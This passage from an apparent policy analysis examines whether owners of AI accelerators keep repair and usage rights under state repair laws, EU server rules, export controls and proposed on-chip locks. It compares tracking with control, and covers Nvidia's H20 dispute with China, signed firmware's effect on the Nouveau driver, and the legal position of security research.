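Connecticut, Texas and Washington wrote their laws mainly for consumer goods. The association's claim may therefore hold for critical infrastructure, but it would be wrong if applied to servers. Minnesota's exemption uses a federal definition that covers only systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the country. A university laboratory's AI server would rarely meet that test, so its owner probably has repair rights in Minnesota as well as Colorado.

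### Colorado's critical-infrastructure bill

Colorado's repair law for digital equipment took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars manufacturers from withholding the information and parts needed for repairs or requiring owners to use authorised repairers, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-090 Fiscal Note* (2026). Less than six weeks after the law took effect, Senators Carson and Snyder introduced SB26-090, which would exempt critical-infrastructure technology.

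A Senate committee approved the bill 5–0, and on 16 April the full Senate passed it 22–13 after amending it unanimously. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, the version sent to the House let the state attorney general review whether a product qualified. The attorney general would consider whether buyers would use the equipment in critical infrastructure, and whether the maker sold it under business or government contracts rather than in shops.

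Cisco and IBM supported the bill, according to KUNC's *State lawmakers stand up for Colorado's landmark Right to Repair consumer protections* (2026). Supporters argued that repair information could show attackers how to break into power grids, sewer systems and military networks. Representative Anthony Hartsook, a House sponsor, said America's adversaries learn how a device works and then reverse-engineer it to get inside. The Consumer Technology Association added that legislators had already exempted safety communications and some energy equipment in 2024, and that an attack on one connected system could spread to another.

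Opponents replied that equipment is critical only because of where it is used. Stacey Higginbotham of Consumer Reports pointed out that water plants and government agencies buy the same laptops and servers as everyone else, so the exemption might stop ordinary owners from repairing theirs. She also warned that under the bill a rural water plant might have to wait for an authorised technician to replace a failed hard drive in a server, which should be a simple job. The owner of a one-person IT company that serves several county jails likewise said that a network switch in a jail is often the same model as one in a law firm.

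Todd Bone, who had repaired equipment in government data centres for more than 35 years, raised another objection. Bone testified that manufacturers had often declared this equipment obsolete and stopped servicing it, while the Air Force kept some of it in use for over 15 years. Bone has a commercial interest in repairing used equipment, but the problem is real and would also affect accelerators that outlast their maker's support.

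The House committee heard the bill on 27 April. The witnesses for it included Cisco and six trade groups or coalitions, but nobody from IBM, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-090* (2026). Recyclers, repair groups, environmentalists and a small-business federation spoke against it. The official record lists the security researcher Billy Rios as seeking amendments, although KUNC counts Rios among the experts who rejected the bill. Rios argued that owners under attack have to act quickly and may need the restricted tools to do so. After almost three hours, the committee accepted one amendment and then shelved the bill.

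The opponents had the better argument about published manuals. A foreign government can buy the same server and take it apart, so a design that depends on keeping the manual secret is already weak. In an accelerator with signed firmware, security depends on the private key, which a repairer doesn't need. The supporters had a stronger case on tools that give privileged access, because a stolen copy could let an intruder into many machines. That risk justifies restricting those tools, but not exempting every device that might go into a power station. One of the bill's opponents offered to accept an exemption for a specific list of products, which would have been a more sensible compromise.

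If the bill had passed, an accelerator would easily have met the attorney general's second test, since makers sell these chips mainly to businesses. Whether it met the first test would have depended on the buyer. A chip that helps run a power grid might have met it, while the same model in a university probably would not. A manufacturer could still have treated both chips as exempt until somebody challenged it. The question may come up again, because Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supports the repair laws but has acknowledged that they may need future exclusions.

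### European rules for servers

The European Union regulates server design directly, whoever buys the servers. Since March 2020, Regulation 2019/424 has barred manufacturers from joining, fastening or sealing certain components, including processors, memory, motherboards and expansion or graphics cards, in ways that prevent their removal for repair or reuse. The regulation excludes some large machines, including servers with more than four processor sockets. A typical server with eight accelerators can still be covered, because it has only two central processors.

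An H100 sold as a plug-in card clearly counts as an expansion card, but it is less clear whether Nvidia's larger modules do, since they attach to their own board. The rule would prevent a maker from gluing the card into the server. It would not clearly prevent a sealed enclosure around the card's own circuits if the owner could still remove the whole card. If removing the card wiped its keys, the owner could argue that the seal prevented reuse, but a maker might answer that the card could be physically detached, as the rule required. Software pairing is not a joining or sealing technique.

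The regulation also requires makers to offer the latest firmware, either free or at a fair price, from two years after a model's launch until eight years after they sell the last unit. Security updates must be free from the start. This helps owners of old machines, but it entitles them only to the firmware the maker chooses to release. They have no right under the regulation to alter it or return to an earlier version, so a new release could add a lock and still comply. The European Commission was due to review the regulation by March 2022, and a revision could extend it to software locks.

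The repair directive, Directive 2024/1799, is more relevant. Since 31 July 2026, it has forbidden manufacturers to use contract terms, hardware or software to impede repair without a legitimate and objective reason, and the products it covers include servers. However, it applies only to goods bought by consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. It could help a hobbyist with a second-hand server at home, but not a university or cloud company. A manufacturer might also be able to show that a governance lock has a legitimate reason, especially if a law required it.

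### Right-to-compute laws and federal power

Right-to-compute laws, which are newer than repair laws, protect the ability to use a machine rather than to restore it. Montana enacted the first in April 2025. Montana's law requires state and local restrictions on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. This is close to the standard American courts apply to limits on free speech. Legislators in other states, including New Hampshire, have proposed similar protections.

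If Montana itself required usage licences for accelerators, an owner would have a strong case against the requirement. But the state's existing law limits governments rather than companies, so Nvidia could still sell a chip in Montana with a commercial lock like its old limit on crypto mining. The phrase "lawful purposes" also weakens the law's protection, because running a chip without a licence would be unlawful if federal law required one.

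A state could not override that federal law. Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails over a state law when a company cannot obey both, or when the state law would obstruct Congress's aims. Courts are particularly likely to find such a conflict in foreign trade. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies doing business in Burma, because Congress had given the president control over sanctions on that country. A state law that let owners disable location verification on exported chips would probably fail for the same reason.

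The answer is less clear for chips that stay in the United States. The Chip Security Act's requirements apply only to exported chips, but a manufacturer might find it cheaper to put the same firmware in all its chips. If a Colorado owner then challenged a pairing check in that firmware, the manufacturer could not truthfully say that federal law required the check on that owner's chip. It might instead argue that American chips often go abroad later and that unlocked ones would defeat the Act. A court would have to decide whether Congress wanted domestic chips to have this protection even though it did not require it.

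### Compensation for a lock added after the sale

An owner who can't remove a lock might want payment for it. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay owners when it takes private property for public use. This clearly applies when officials take possession of goods. In 2015, for example, the Supreme Court ruled for raisin growers who had to hand over part of their crop. A governance lock is different because the owner keeps the chip but can't use it freely.

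For restrictions of this kind, courts usually weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations at the time of purchase and the character of the government's action. Equipment owners start with a weaker claim than landowners. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court required compensation, with some exceptions, for regulations that deprive land of all its value. But it said that owners of other property should expect that new rules might make their goods worthless, at least where the goods' only economic use is sale or manufacture for sale.

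The federal ban on bump stocks, attachments that let a rifle fire rapidly, is a discouraging precedent for owners seeking compensation. A 2018 rule required owners to destroy or surrender devices they had bought when the government considered them legal. A federal appeals court refused compensation in 2021 because an older ban on machine guns had already limited what people could own. The Supreme Court later struck down the rule on other grounds. The government could similarly argue that buyers of advanced accelerators always knew export controls applied to the chips.

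The owner's claim would be stronger if Congress required usage licences for chips already installed in American data centres, because those buyers would have paid for years of unrestricted computing and had little reason to expect a licence requirement for domestic use. An owner whose licence was renewed promptly would struggle to show much loss, but a complete refusal to renew might leave the owner with a worthless chip. The claim would be strongest if the government had required a tamper-responding enclosure and a false alarm caused the chip to destroy itself, because the owner would have lost the property itself rather than some uses of it.

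The Chip Security Act would probably produce few such claims. It mostly affects chips exported after the rule takes effect, and their buyers would know about the requirement when they paid. Many of those buyers would be foreign companies, and the Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. The point isn't entirely settled, because older decisions allowed some foreigners to claim compensation. Still, a Malaysian cloud company would have a harder case than an American one.

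Owners might instead sue the manufacturer. Apple agreed to a settlement of up to $500 million, cited by Perzanowski, after it released an update that secretly slowed iPhones with old batteries. Sony also settled a class action after a 2010 update stopped PlayStation 3 owners from running other operating systems, a feature some laboratories had used to build cheap computing clusters. Both companies chose to remove something customers had paid for. A chipmaker that added a lock because a statute required it would have a much better defence, and its sales contracts might already make the buyer responsible for complying with export rules. Owners would be safer if a law imposing locks on existing chips also set out who pays when a renewal is late or a sensor gives a wrong reading.

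## Is control over an owned chip a different harm from surveillance?

Compensating an owner for a lock requires deciding what the owner lost. Supporters of location checks usually respond to concerns about privacy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that data-centre operators already track each GPU's power use and temperature, and that a location check would not reveal which models a chip trains or what data it processes. This is a good answer to fears of surveillance, but it doesn't address an owner's fear of being prevented from using the chip.

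### Four kinds of chip

An outsider can learn about a chip's work without limiting it, or limit the work without learning anything about it. That makes four combinations:

| | Sends information to an outsider | Sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts the owner | Tracked lock: the chip runs only after an online licence check | Silent lock: the chip blocks some jobs by itself |
| Doesn't restrict the owner | Tracker: the chip reports its location and runs anything | Open chip: the chip runs anything and reports nothing |

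Representative Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would create a tracked lock. According to Newsroom America, it would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, is a tracker. A small program on the customer's server streams readings to Nvidia's cloud service, and Chinascope reports Nvidia's assurance that its servers cannot write anything back to the chips. The old limit on Ethereum mining was a silent lock, since the card detected mining and slowed down without needing to tell anyone. Today's H100 is close to an open chip if the owner leaves out the monitoring software, although it still rejects unsigned firmware.

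Office machines show that people can have quite different reasons for objecting to restrictions and to surveillance. Many colour photocopiers will not copy banknotes, though they don't report the attempt. This can frustrate a teacher who wants a picture of a dollar bill for a worksheet, which American law allows if the picture is one-sided and much larger or smaller than the real note. Many colour laser printers add faint yellow dots to each page that encode the printer's serial number and often the time of printing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, decoded one manufacturer's dots in 2005. The dots don't stop anyone from printing, but they could expose a whistleblower.

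A silent lock on accelerators could have the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose a university installs chips that block one forbidden kind of training job, but also block 1 in 1,000 lawful jobs. If it runs 2,000 lawful jobs a day, it loses about two a day, or 730 a year, even though no data leaves the site. Better encryption or stricter rules on data retention would not recover those jobs, so the harm isn't a loss of privacy.

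Wrong blocks could greatly outnumber right ones, even at only two a day. If 1 job in 100,000 is forbidden, a forbidden job would arrive at the site about every 50 days, and in that time the lock would block about 100 lawful jobs. Even if the lock caught every forbidden job, about 99% of its blocks would be wrong. The errors would probably also fall unevenly, because the chip has to recognise a job by its pattern of computation. Most research groups might never notice the lock, while a group whose lawful work resembled the forbidden kind might be blocked every week.

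These errors would be harder to correct because the lock would report nothing to the maker. If it did report, the maker could see hundreds of blocked jobs at one laboratory and suspect a fault. Without reports, the maker would find out only if the laboratory complained, and the laboratory may blame its own software. An owner may therefore have to give up some privacy to get a mistake fixed.

### Ownership, freedom and prevention by design

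Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of separate powers. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré gave the classic list in his essay *Ownership* (1961). Its eleven items include the rights to possess a thing, use it, manage it (decide who else uses it and how), take income from it, and sell or destroy it. It also includes "absence of term", meaning that ownership has no expiry date.

A usage licence would leave the owner in possession of the chip but restrict most of these other powers. The owner could not run it, lend it or rent it out once the licence expired. A tracker removes none of these powers directly, and privacy is not on Honoré's list. This is good evidence that losing control and losing privacy are different kinds of harm. It is weaker evidence of how serious the loss of control is, because Honoré did not think an owner needed every item on the list; a landlord, for example,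 still owns a flat that a tenant has the right to occupy.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom gives a reason to object even to a lock that has never blocked anything. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree when somebody else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, whether or not that person uses it. A slave with a kind master may do as they please, but only while the master stays kind. By the same reasoning, if a chip's maker can add restrictions through a signed update, the owner runs every job with the maker's permission.

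CNAS recommends something close to this. It argues that once governments have required the security features in the most powerful chips, "they need not be used immediately", but they would allow a quick response to new threats. A dormant lock blocks none of the owner's jobs, but the owner has already lost some freedom in Pettit's terms.

Pettit objects only to power that the people subject to it cannot control, so a restriction need not make anyone unfree if voters can repeal it and courts can review it. That defence would cover much of a domestic licensing law. It would do little for the Chip Security Act, which applies to exported chips, because a cloud company in Malaysia has no vote in congressional elections. Pettit was also writing about people, whereas companies own most accelerators, and a company's freedom matters mainly for its effects on the people who depend on it.

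The theory could also apply too broadly. A farmer who needs spare parts depends on a supplier's goodwill, and so does an office that rents its software. If all such dependence makes people unfree, a chip lock is nothing special. The objection is more convincing as a claim about degree, since most suppliers can only refuse to help, while whoever holds the signing key can stop a working machine.

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, separates control from surveillance more directly. *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008) describes devices that remain tied to their makers after the sale, and three ways to enforce rules through them. The maker can design the device so that it can't do the forbidden thing, change it later under a court order, or use it to watch the owner, which is the only one of the three that is surveillance.

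Zittrain's example of a later change is a patent case that TiVo, a maker of digital video recorders, won against its competitor EchoStar. In 2006 a Texas judge ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function in most of the infringing machines, including those already in customers' homes. The customers had broken no rule and were not parties to the case. An appeals court suspended the order while EchoStar appealed, and the companies settled in 2011. The judge could make this order only because EchoStar still had control over machines that customers were using.

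Punishment after the fact still lets people break a rule in an emergency, or because they believe it is invalid, and then defend themselves in court. Prevention by design removes that choice, so courts have fewer chances to discover that a rule is bad.

### Problems that privacy protection would leave

Vipra argues in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* that such controls would cause problems even if designers fully protected privacy and data security. According to Vipra, advocates of the controls want temporary licences, which would let the hardware provider or a third party decide how and for what purpose people use a chip. Universities and companies could then be unable to train AI models in the direction they wanted. In a market with so few suppliers, this would harm new competitors and innovation.

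Vipra also warns of function creep, the spread of a law or technology beyond its original purpose. Police departments may introduce facial recognition to find missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance. Similarly, a government that acquired an off-switch to deal with smuggling might use it on lawful computing it found inconvenient, or to favour some companies over others.

The argument about licences best supports the claim that control is a separate harm, because it would be just as strong if nobody collected any data. The facial recognition example is less useful here because it is about surveillance. Vipra goes too far in calling the restrictions "entirely arbitrary", since a legislature could define them narrowly and let owners appeal. The prediction about competition is plausible but untested. Vipra supports it by citing Bob Young, a former chief executive of the software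 company Red Hat, who thought computer hardware improved faster than software because it was freer. Decades of shrinking transistors probably explain much more of the difference.

CNAS hopes that on-chip mechanisms would help governments verify agreements with each other, but Vipra replies that the United States could not prove that it was not keeping unmonitored chips or hidden access for itself. Other countries would then have more reason to build their own chips. If they succeeded, the locks would restrict only the owners who still used American chips.

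### The case that a silent lock takes nothing

Defenders of the locks can point out that Honoré's own list includes a ban on harmful use. Owning a knife does not include the right to stab someone with it. Buyers of accelerators have also had less freedom than most owners from the start. *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that American export controls apply to GPU hardware "in perpetuity", so even operators outside the United States may face liability. A Malaysian company that buys an H100 does not acquire a right to send it to China in breach of those controls. If the chip stopped working on arrival there, the company would lose only the ability to use it where it had no right to send it.

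People already accept some locks like this. Since the 1990s, the European Union has required heavy lorries to have speed limiters that hold them to about 90 kilometres an hour. Few people would say that a haulage company has lost part of its property because its lorries can't go faster.

A lock that sends no reports may also be the least intrusive way to enforce a rule. Without one, officials might have to search the records of thousands of lawful jobs to find a forbidden job. A hospital, or a company with secret research, could sensibly prefer a chip that blocked a narrow class of work to having its records searched. The lock would also treat every owner alike, whereas an inspector might single some out.

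Punishing misuse after the fact may not be a realistic alternative to preventing it. American courts can do little to a smuggler in Shenzhen, and some harms, such as an engineered epidemic, are too large to undo. CNAS includes cyberattacks and the design of new biological weapons among the possible misuses of advanced AI.

This argument works for a lock that blocks exactly what the law forbids, under a rule the buyer knew about when buying. The banknote block comes fairly close, apart from the teacher's worksheet. The further a real accelerator lock would fall short of that ideal, the less the argument justifies it.

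### Error, emergencies, appeals and later rules

Courts and inspectors make mistakes too, but a mistaken lock puts the burden on the owner until someone corrects it. An owner who is wrongly accused can often keep working until the authorities prove their case, whereas an owner whose chip is wrongly locked has to stop at once and prove the lock wrong before starting again.

Better detection would reduce this problem but probably not remove it. Laws often depend on a person's purpose, which a chip can't measure. Two laboratories could run identical computations to train a model on biological sequences, one to design a vaccine and the other to design a weapon.

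Emergencies cause a related problem, because a lock enforces a rule even when breaking it would be the lesser evil. The EPA dealt with a similar problem in 2012, when it changed its rules so that makers of ambulances and fire engines could prevent pollution controls from cutting the engine's power in an emergency. The danger from chip locks is easy to exaggerate, because most proposals would lock only data-centre chips, not the GPUs that Nvidia says are built into CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems. A hospital that relied on a data centre to analyse its scans would be at greater risk. An emergency override could help if the owner could use it without waiting for permission.

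The lack of an appeal is mainly an institutional problem. Under a usage licence, the owner at least knows which authority refused, whereas a silent lock may leave the owner with only a failed job, no stated reason and no official to contact. But a law could require the maker to publish the blocking rule and answer complaints within a few days. American owners can also sometimes challenge a rule in court before breaking it, which weakens Zittrain's point about untested rules, though this option is much less useful to foreign owners.

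Rules that change after purchase are harder to defend, because the argument for the locks depended on buyers knowing what they were getting. CNAS treats it as an advantage that governments could deliver new export rules through "a simple software update". Its proposed security module would block a chip that lacked up-to-date firmware. Someone else could therefore change the permitted uses of a chip after the owner had paid for it.

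Defenders can fairly answer that the law changes too, with or without locks. In November 2026, BIS announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia, because it considered the risk of diversion there too high. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that BIS wanted to stop Chinese developers from using foreign data centres remotely. Nvidia warned that customers could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). A cloud company that relied on such clients could lose much of its income even if its chips had no locks.

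Still, that company could ask a lawyer whether the rule covered a particular client, apply for a licence or wind down a contract over several weeks. An update might cut off the client as soon as it was installed, even if the rule did not really cover that client. A lock therefore takes away the time and room for judgement that a change in the law normally leaves. For this reason, a lock that someone else can rewrite is a more serious loss to the owner than a fixed restriction, even if all the owner's jobs have run so far.

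### Nvidia, China and the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether others could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely. The H20 is Nvidia's weaker chip for the Chinese market. The Trump administration had blocked its sale to China in April, then allowed it again about two weeks before the summons. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more.

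Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's announcement. The announcement cited unnamed American experts who supposedly regarded Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies as mature, but it described no test of an H20. The regulator relied on China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Those laws largely concern data, but the regulator was also worried that the chips could be shut down remotely.

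Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door, meaning a hidden way in. In early August it published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which Heise's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling* also reports. The reply compares a chip with an off-switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia calls such a switch a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It accepts features such as "find my phone" because they are optional and users control them. Its test is whether software operates "with the user's knowledge and consent".

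The reply's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving officials a way to obtain the keys. It is a better precedent for surveillance than for control, because it was meant to let the government listen to calls, not stop them. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze published its best-known flaw, which let users keep the encryption while evading the government's access. This suggests that determined owners might get around a governance lock. It is weaker evidence that outsiders would take control of everybody's chips, though an off-switch with one master key would create that risk.

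Nvidia's consent test is sensible, but the company has since applied it loosely. When Nvidia confirmed its location software in December 2025, customers could choose whether to install it, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that BIS audits use its records. Nvidia has made the tool compulsory for some foreign cloud companies. Those companies know about the tracking, but it is less clear whether they have consented, because customers of a dominant supplier have little choice but to accept its terms. The test also doesn't settle what happens when a chip passes to a new owner who hasn't agreed to anything.

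None of this strictly contradicts the August statement, since Fleet Intelligence only reports. Nvidia has conceded tracking but still opposes remote disabling, so it evidently treats them as separate demands. This distinction has a technical basis. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that software experts think Nvidia could add location checks without weakening its chips' security.

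Nvidia's statement also had a commercial basis. Few Chinese customers would want a chip that the US government could switch off, and Nvidia was trying to win those customers back when it published the statement. It kept a strong interest in the Chinese market afterwards. In January 2026 the United States began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). At the Senate hearing in December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Jensen Huang of putting national security at risk to boost profits (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

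Nvidia's commercial motive makes it an unreliable defender of owner control, though it doesn't make the security argument wrong. Rohlf makes a similar argument about a single flaw in shared firmware. In August 2025 Nvidia called hardware integrity "nonnegotiable". Sixteen months later, Huang told senators in written testimony (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's responsibility was to comply fully. That principle would commit Nvidia to building an off-switch if Congress ever required one.

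The H20 episode gives some support to Vipra's prediction about other countries. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by 12 August 2025 Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging firms from using the chip, especially for government work. A suspected lock can apparently deter buyers almost as much as a real one. But China had other reasons to discourage the H20. Geopolitechs notes that Chinese scepticism rose sharply after American officials publicly dismissed the chip as old technology and said that selling it could curb the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor.

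### How tractors and accelerators differ

Deere imposed most of its locks for its own benefit, apart from the one on emissions. A government would impose a governance lock, through the chip's maker, to protect people who have no part in the sale, which is a much better reason than selling more spare parts. But a government lock would also leave owners with fewer ways to challenge it. Farmers could sue Deere under competition law and get a settlement, but the owner of a chip with a lock required by statute would usually have to persuade a legislature to change the law.

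Some accelerator buyers have far more bargaining power than any farmer. The largest cloud companies order chips by the thousand and employ their own engineers and lawyers, and Google designs its own chips. Smaller foreign cloud companies are in a weaker position. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly ordered them to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the reaction that the order "will definitely hurt business". If Nvidia can dictate where these companies' revenue comes from, they probably can't refuse a lock. A university with a single server would have even less influence. The largest buyers might also negotiate exemptions for themselves, leaving the locked chips with the owners least able to cope with the lock's mistakes.

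The strongest argument for locking accelerators is that their misuse can harm other people. A farmer who defeats an emissions lock adds a little pollution to the local air, while the misuse of a large AI cluster could affect people in many countries. But the danger depends heavily on how many chips someone controls. Meta described 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, which is about 864,000 chip-days of work. A laboratory with eight H100s would need almost 300 years to do the same.

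More efficient training methods would shorten that time, and someone could use a downloaded model in a cyberattack with far fewer chips than it took to train it. Even so, a government could lock large clusters and exempt small owners without losing much protection against dangerous training runs. It would have to count the chips each person or company controls across all purchases, because a smuggler could otherwise build a large cluster from small exempt orders.

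## Effects on researchers

An exemption for small owners would cover many university laboratories, but researchers need different things from a chip. A lock that barely affects a group training AI models could completely block the work of a group that rewrites drivers or looks for security flaws.

Academic AI groups mostly need affordable chips that run any program. They use Nvidia's standard software and rarely touch the firmware, so signed firmware affects them little. A usage licence could affect them more, because a small group has few spare chips and nobody assigned to handle renewals. No accelerator has such a licence yet, so this is conjecture, and nobody has measured how much work a group would lose. The closest existing case is the mining limit on Nvidia's gaming cards, and Smith had not seen it slow any program other than mining software.

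Researchers who study how a computer divides its hardware among programs often need to change the driver. For example, the driver for Nvidia's Tegra chips gives each program a turn on the GPU by default. *GCAPS* (2024) describes a modified driver that lets an urgent task interrupt a less urgent one. The change made response times more predictable, which matters in a machine such as a self-driving car.

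Security researchers need sample chips and legal protection to examine the firmware and silicon, and they may damage a chip in the process. Tamper response would be particularly hard on them, because each attempt to open an enclosure could disable an accelerator that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

### Nouveau and signed firmware

The best evidence that a chip lock can hold back outside developers comes from Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia GPUs. Its developers began in 2007 and had to work out how the hardware behaved. In *Implementing Open-Source CUDA Runtime*, Kato (2013) complained that Nvidia's closed software limited what systems researchers could study, but found Nouveau reliable enough to support good research. In one such project, *Gdev*, Kato, McThrow and colleagues (2012) had the operating system manage the GPU directly and shortened the running time of some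 programs by up to 49%.

In September 2014 an Nvidia engineer warned Nouveau's developers that some functions of Nvidia's new Maxwell chips would work only with firmware that the company had signed. The list of restricted functions was short, but the engineer expected it to "slowly grow over future hardware generations" (Ritger, 2014, *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*).

In April 2015 Nouveau could display a picture on the new GTX 900 cards but could not use them to accelerate graphics, according to Slashdot's *NVIDIA's New GPUs Are Very Open-Source Unfriendly*. Nvidia released the firmware needed for acceleration in early 2016, well over a year after the cards went on sale. Phoronix's *NVIDIA's Signed Firmware Blobs Land In Linux-Firmware Git* noted that Nouveau still couldn't change the chips' speed. For the next generation, Pascal, Nvidia took about a year to release the acceleration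 firmware for most chips. In 2017 Nouveau's developers were still waiting for the firmware that controls power and fans.

A card starts at a low clock speed, and its driver has to raise it. Without speed control, Nouveau users were stuck at the starting speed, which Phoronix's *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source* describes as usually very low. The signature check therefore made all demanding work slow for anyone using Nouveau, although it didn't forbid any particular kind of program.

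According to Nouveau's status page, there is "little hope" of speed control for the later Maxwell chips, Pascal or the GV100. Nvidia launched the V100, a data-centre accelerator that uses the GV100, in 2017. More than nine years later, a laboratory with a used V100 still can't run it at full speed with Nouveau.

Owners of newer chips are better off. In May 2022 Nvidia published the source code of its kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. According to Nvidia's *NVIDIA Releases Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*, the Nouveau driver in Linux could use the same firmware as Nvidia's own driver. This works only on chips from the Turing generation of 2018 onwards, which contain an extra processor called the GPU System Processor (GSP). By December 2023, about five years after the first Turing cards were released, Nouveau could use the GSP to run cards at full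 speed, according to *A Nouveau graphics driver update* (Corbet, 2023).

In 2024 Nvidia made its open-source GPU kernel modules the default, and the only supported choice for Blackwell chips (*NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*, 2024). In October 2026 an Nvidia engineer helped present Nova, an open driver that Nvidia and outside developers are building together (Krummrich and Hubbard, 2026, in *Nova*). Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* describes it as the intended successor to Nouveau for Turing and later chips.

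But Nvidia kept the signing key. Airlie, a Red Hat engineer who maintains Linux's graphics code, explains in the slides *nouveau* that Nvidia moved its "secrets" into the GSP before opening the kernel modules. Outsiders can now read and change more of the driver, but the driver does less. Corbet adds that Nvidia doesn't document many of the firmware's functions and may change how drivers communicate with the firmware from one release to the next.

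Recent research shows both the benefit and the limits of this opening. In *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) altered the open kernel driver to record the commands that CUDA sends to the chip, because the part of CUDA that writes them is still closed. They found that newer versions of CUDA start some repeated jobs faster partly because they send fewer commands. They also describe a "growing body of work" on Nvidia's driver since 2022, much of it about security. That is reasonable evidence that opening the code helped, although the AI boom would probably have attracted more research to GPUs anyway.

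Nouveau is strong evidence of harm to driver development and weaker evidence of harm to research. Airlie lists the lack of speed control as one reason the project stagnated, but also mentions that other employers hired away its developers and that only one worked on it full time. Nobody seems to have counted the research projects that signed firmware prevented. Some systems researchers could keep using older cards, or Tegra chips, for which Nvidia had its own open driver. Ordinary AI research used Nvidia's closed driver and was not slowed.

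The episode suggests that a governance lock would do less damage if it were entirely in the firmware, because researchers could still change the driver. But the firmware on Nvidia's later mining-limited cards required a minimum driver version, and a stricter check could reject every driver Nvidia hadn't signed. Work like that of Yan and colleagues would then need Nvidia's approval, even if the researchers had no interest in the lock.

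### Isolated clusters

Some organisations keep their computers off the internet to protect medical records, trade secrets or classified work. These computers would stop working if their chips had to contact a licence server every few weeks. They also couldn't respond to the timing signals used in ping-based location checks, though the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department accept audits or declarations instead.

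Petrie's offline licences solve the connection problem, since a hospital could request the licence files by email from an office computer and carry them into the isolated network on a memory stick. Administrators of isolated clusters already have to bring in software updates in a similar way, so the licences would add work but wouldn't require a new kind of access.

Restarts are a bigger problem because each one wipes out whatever remains of the current licence. The regulator could let isolated sites keep one spare licence per chip to use while they fetch the next one. But if the regulator also demanded proof that a site had used its old licences, as Petrie suggests, the site would have to send out records as well as bring in files.

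Embedded off-switches would suit isolated sites much less well, because a site couldn't keep a spare authorisation and would have to complete a new exchange with the authoriser after every restart. Suppose a site restarts its chips six times a year and needs three days to get each exchange through its security checks. It would lose 18 days of computing a year, or about 5%. Classified sites often control outgoing data more strictly than incoming data, so each exchange could take longer than three days.

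Licence requests would also reveal how many chips a site has and roughly how heavily it uses them. This would matter to a defence laboratory, though perhaps not to a hospital. A government could exempt its own laboratories, but an allied government that bought American chips would still have to disclose this to a foreign regulator or negotiate an exemption. Users of offline licences would therefore still depend on the issuer, even though they would not need an internet connection.

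### The law on studying locks

Security researchers have a better legal position than people who repair data-centre equipment. Section 1201, the American ban on breaking digital locks, has an exemption for good-faith security research that isn't limited to consumer products. As published in the Federal Register, the exemption covers work on a device the researcher lawfully acquired, or on a computer system whose owner or operator has given permission. The researcher must be testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, work in a setting designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make such devices safer.

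A university that owns an accelerator could rely on this exemption to study its firmware, but a group that rents chips in the cloud would need the operator's permission. This makes independent study harder for the researchers least able to buy hardware.

The exemption also fits some questions about governance locks better than others. Whether a smuggler could evade a lock is clearly a security question, while it is less clear that the same is true of whether the lock wrongly blocks lawful jobs. A researcher could measure how often this happens by running lawful jobs and recording which ones fail, without bypassing any protections. But finding out why the chip blocked them might require decrypting its firmware, and the maker could argue that an overly strict rule isn't a security flaw.

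The exemption gives no protection under other laws, including the main federal law against computer hacking. If Congress made it illegal to tamper with a chip's location software, for example, a researcher could comply with copyright law and still commit an offence. To protect researchers, Congress would need to write an exception into the new law.

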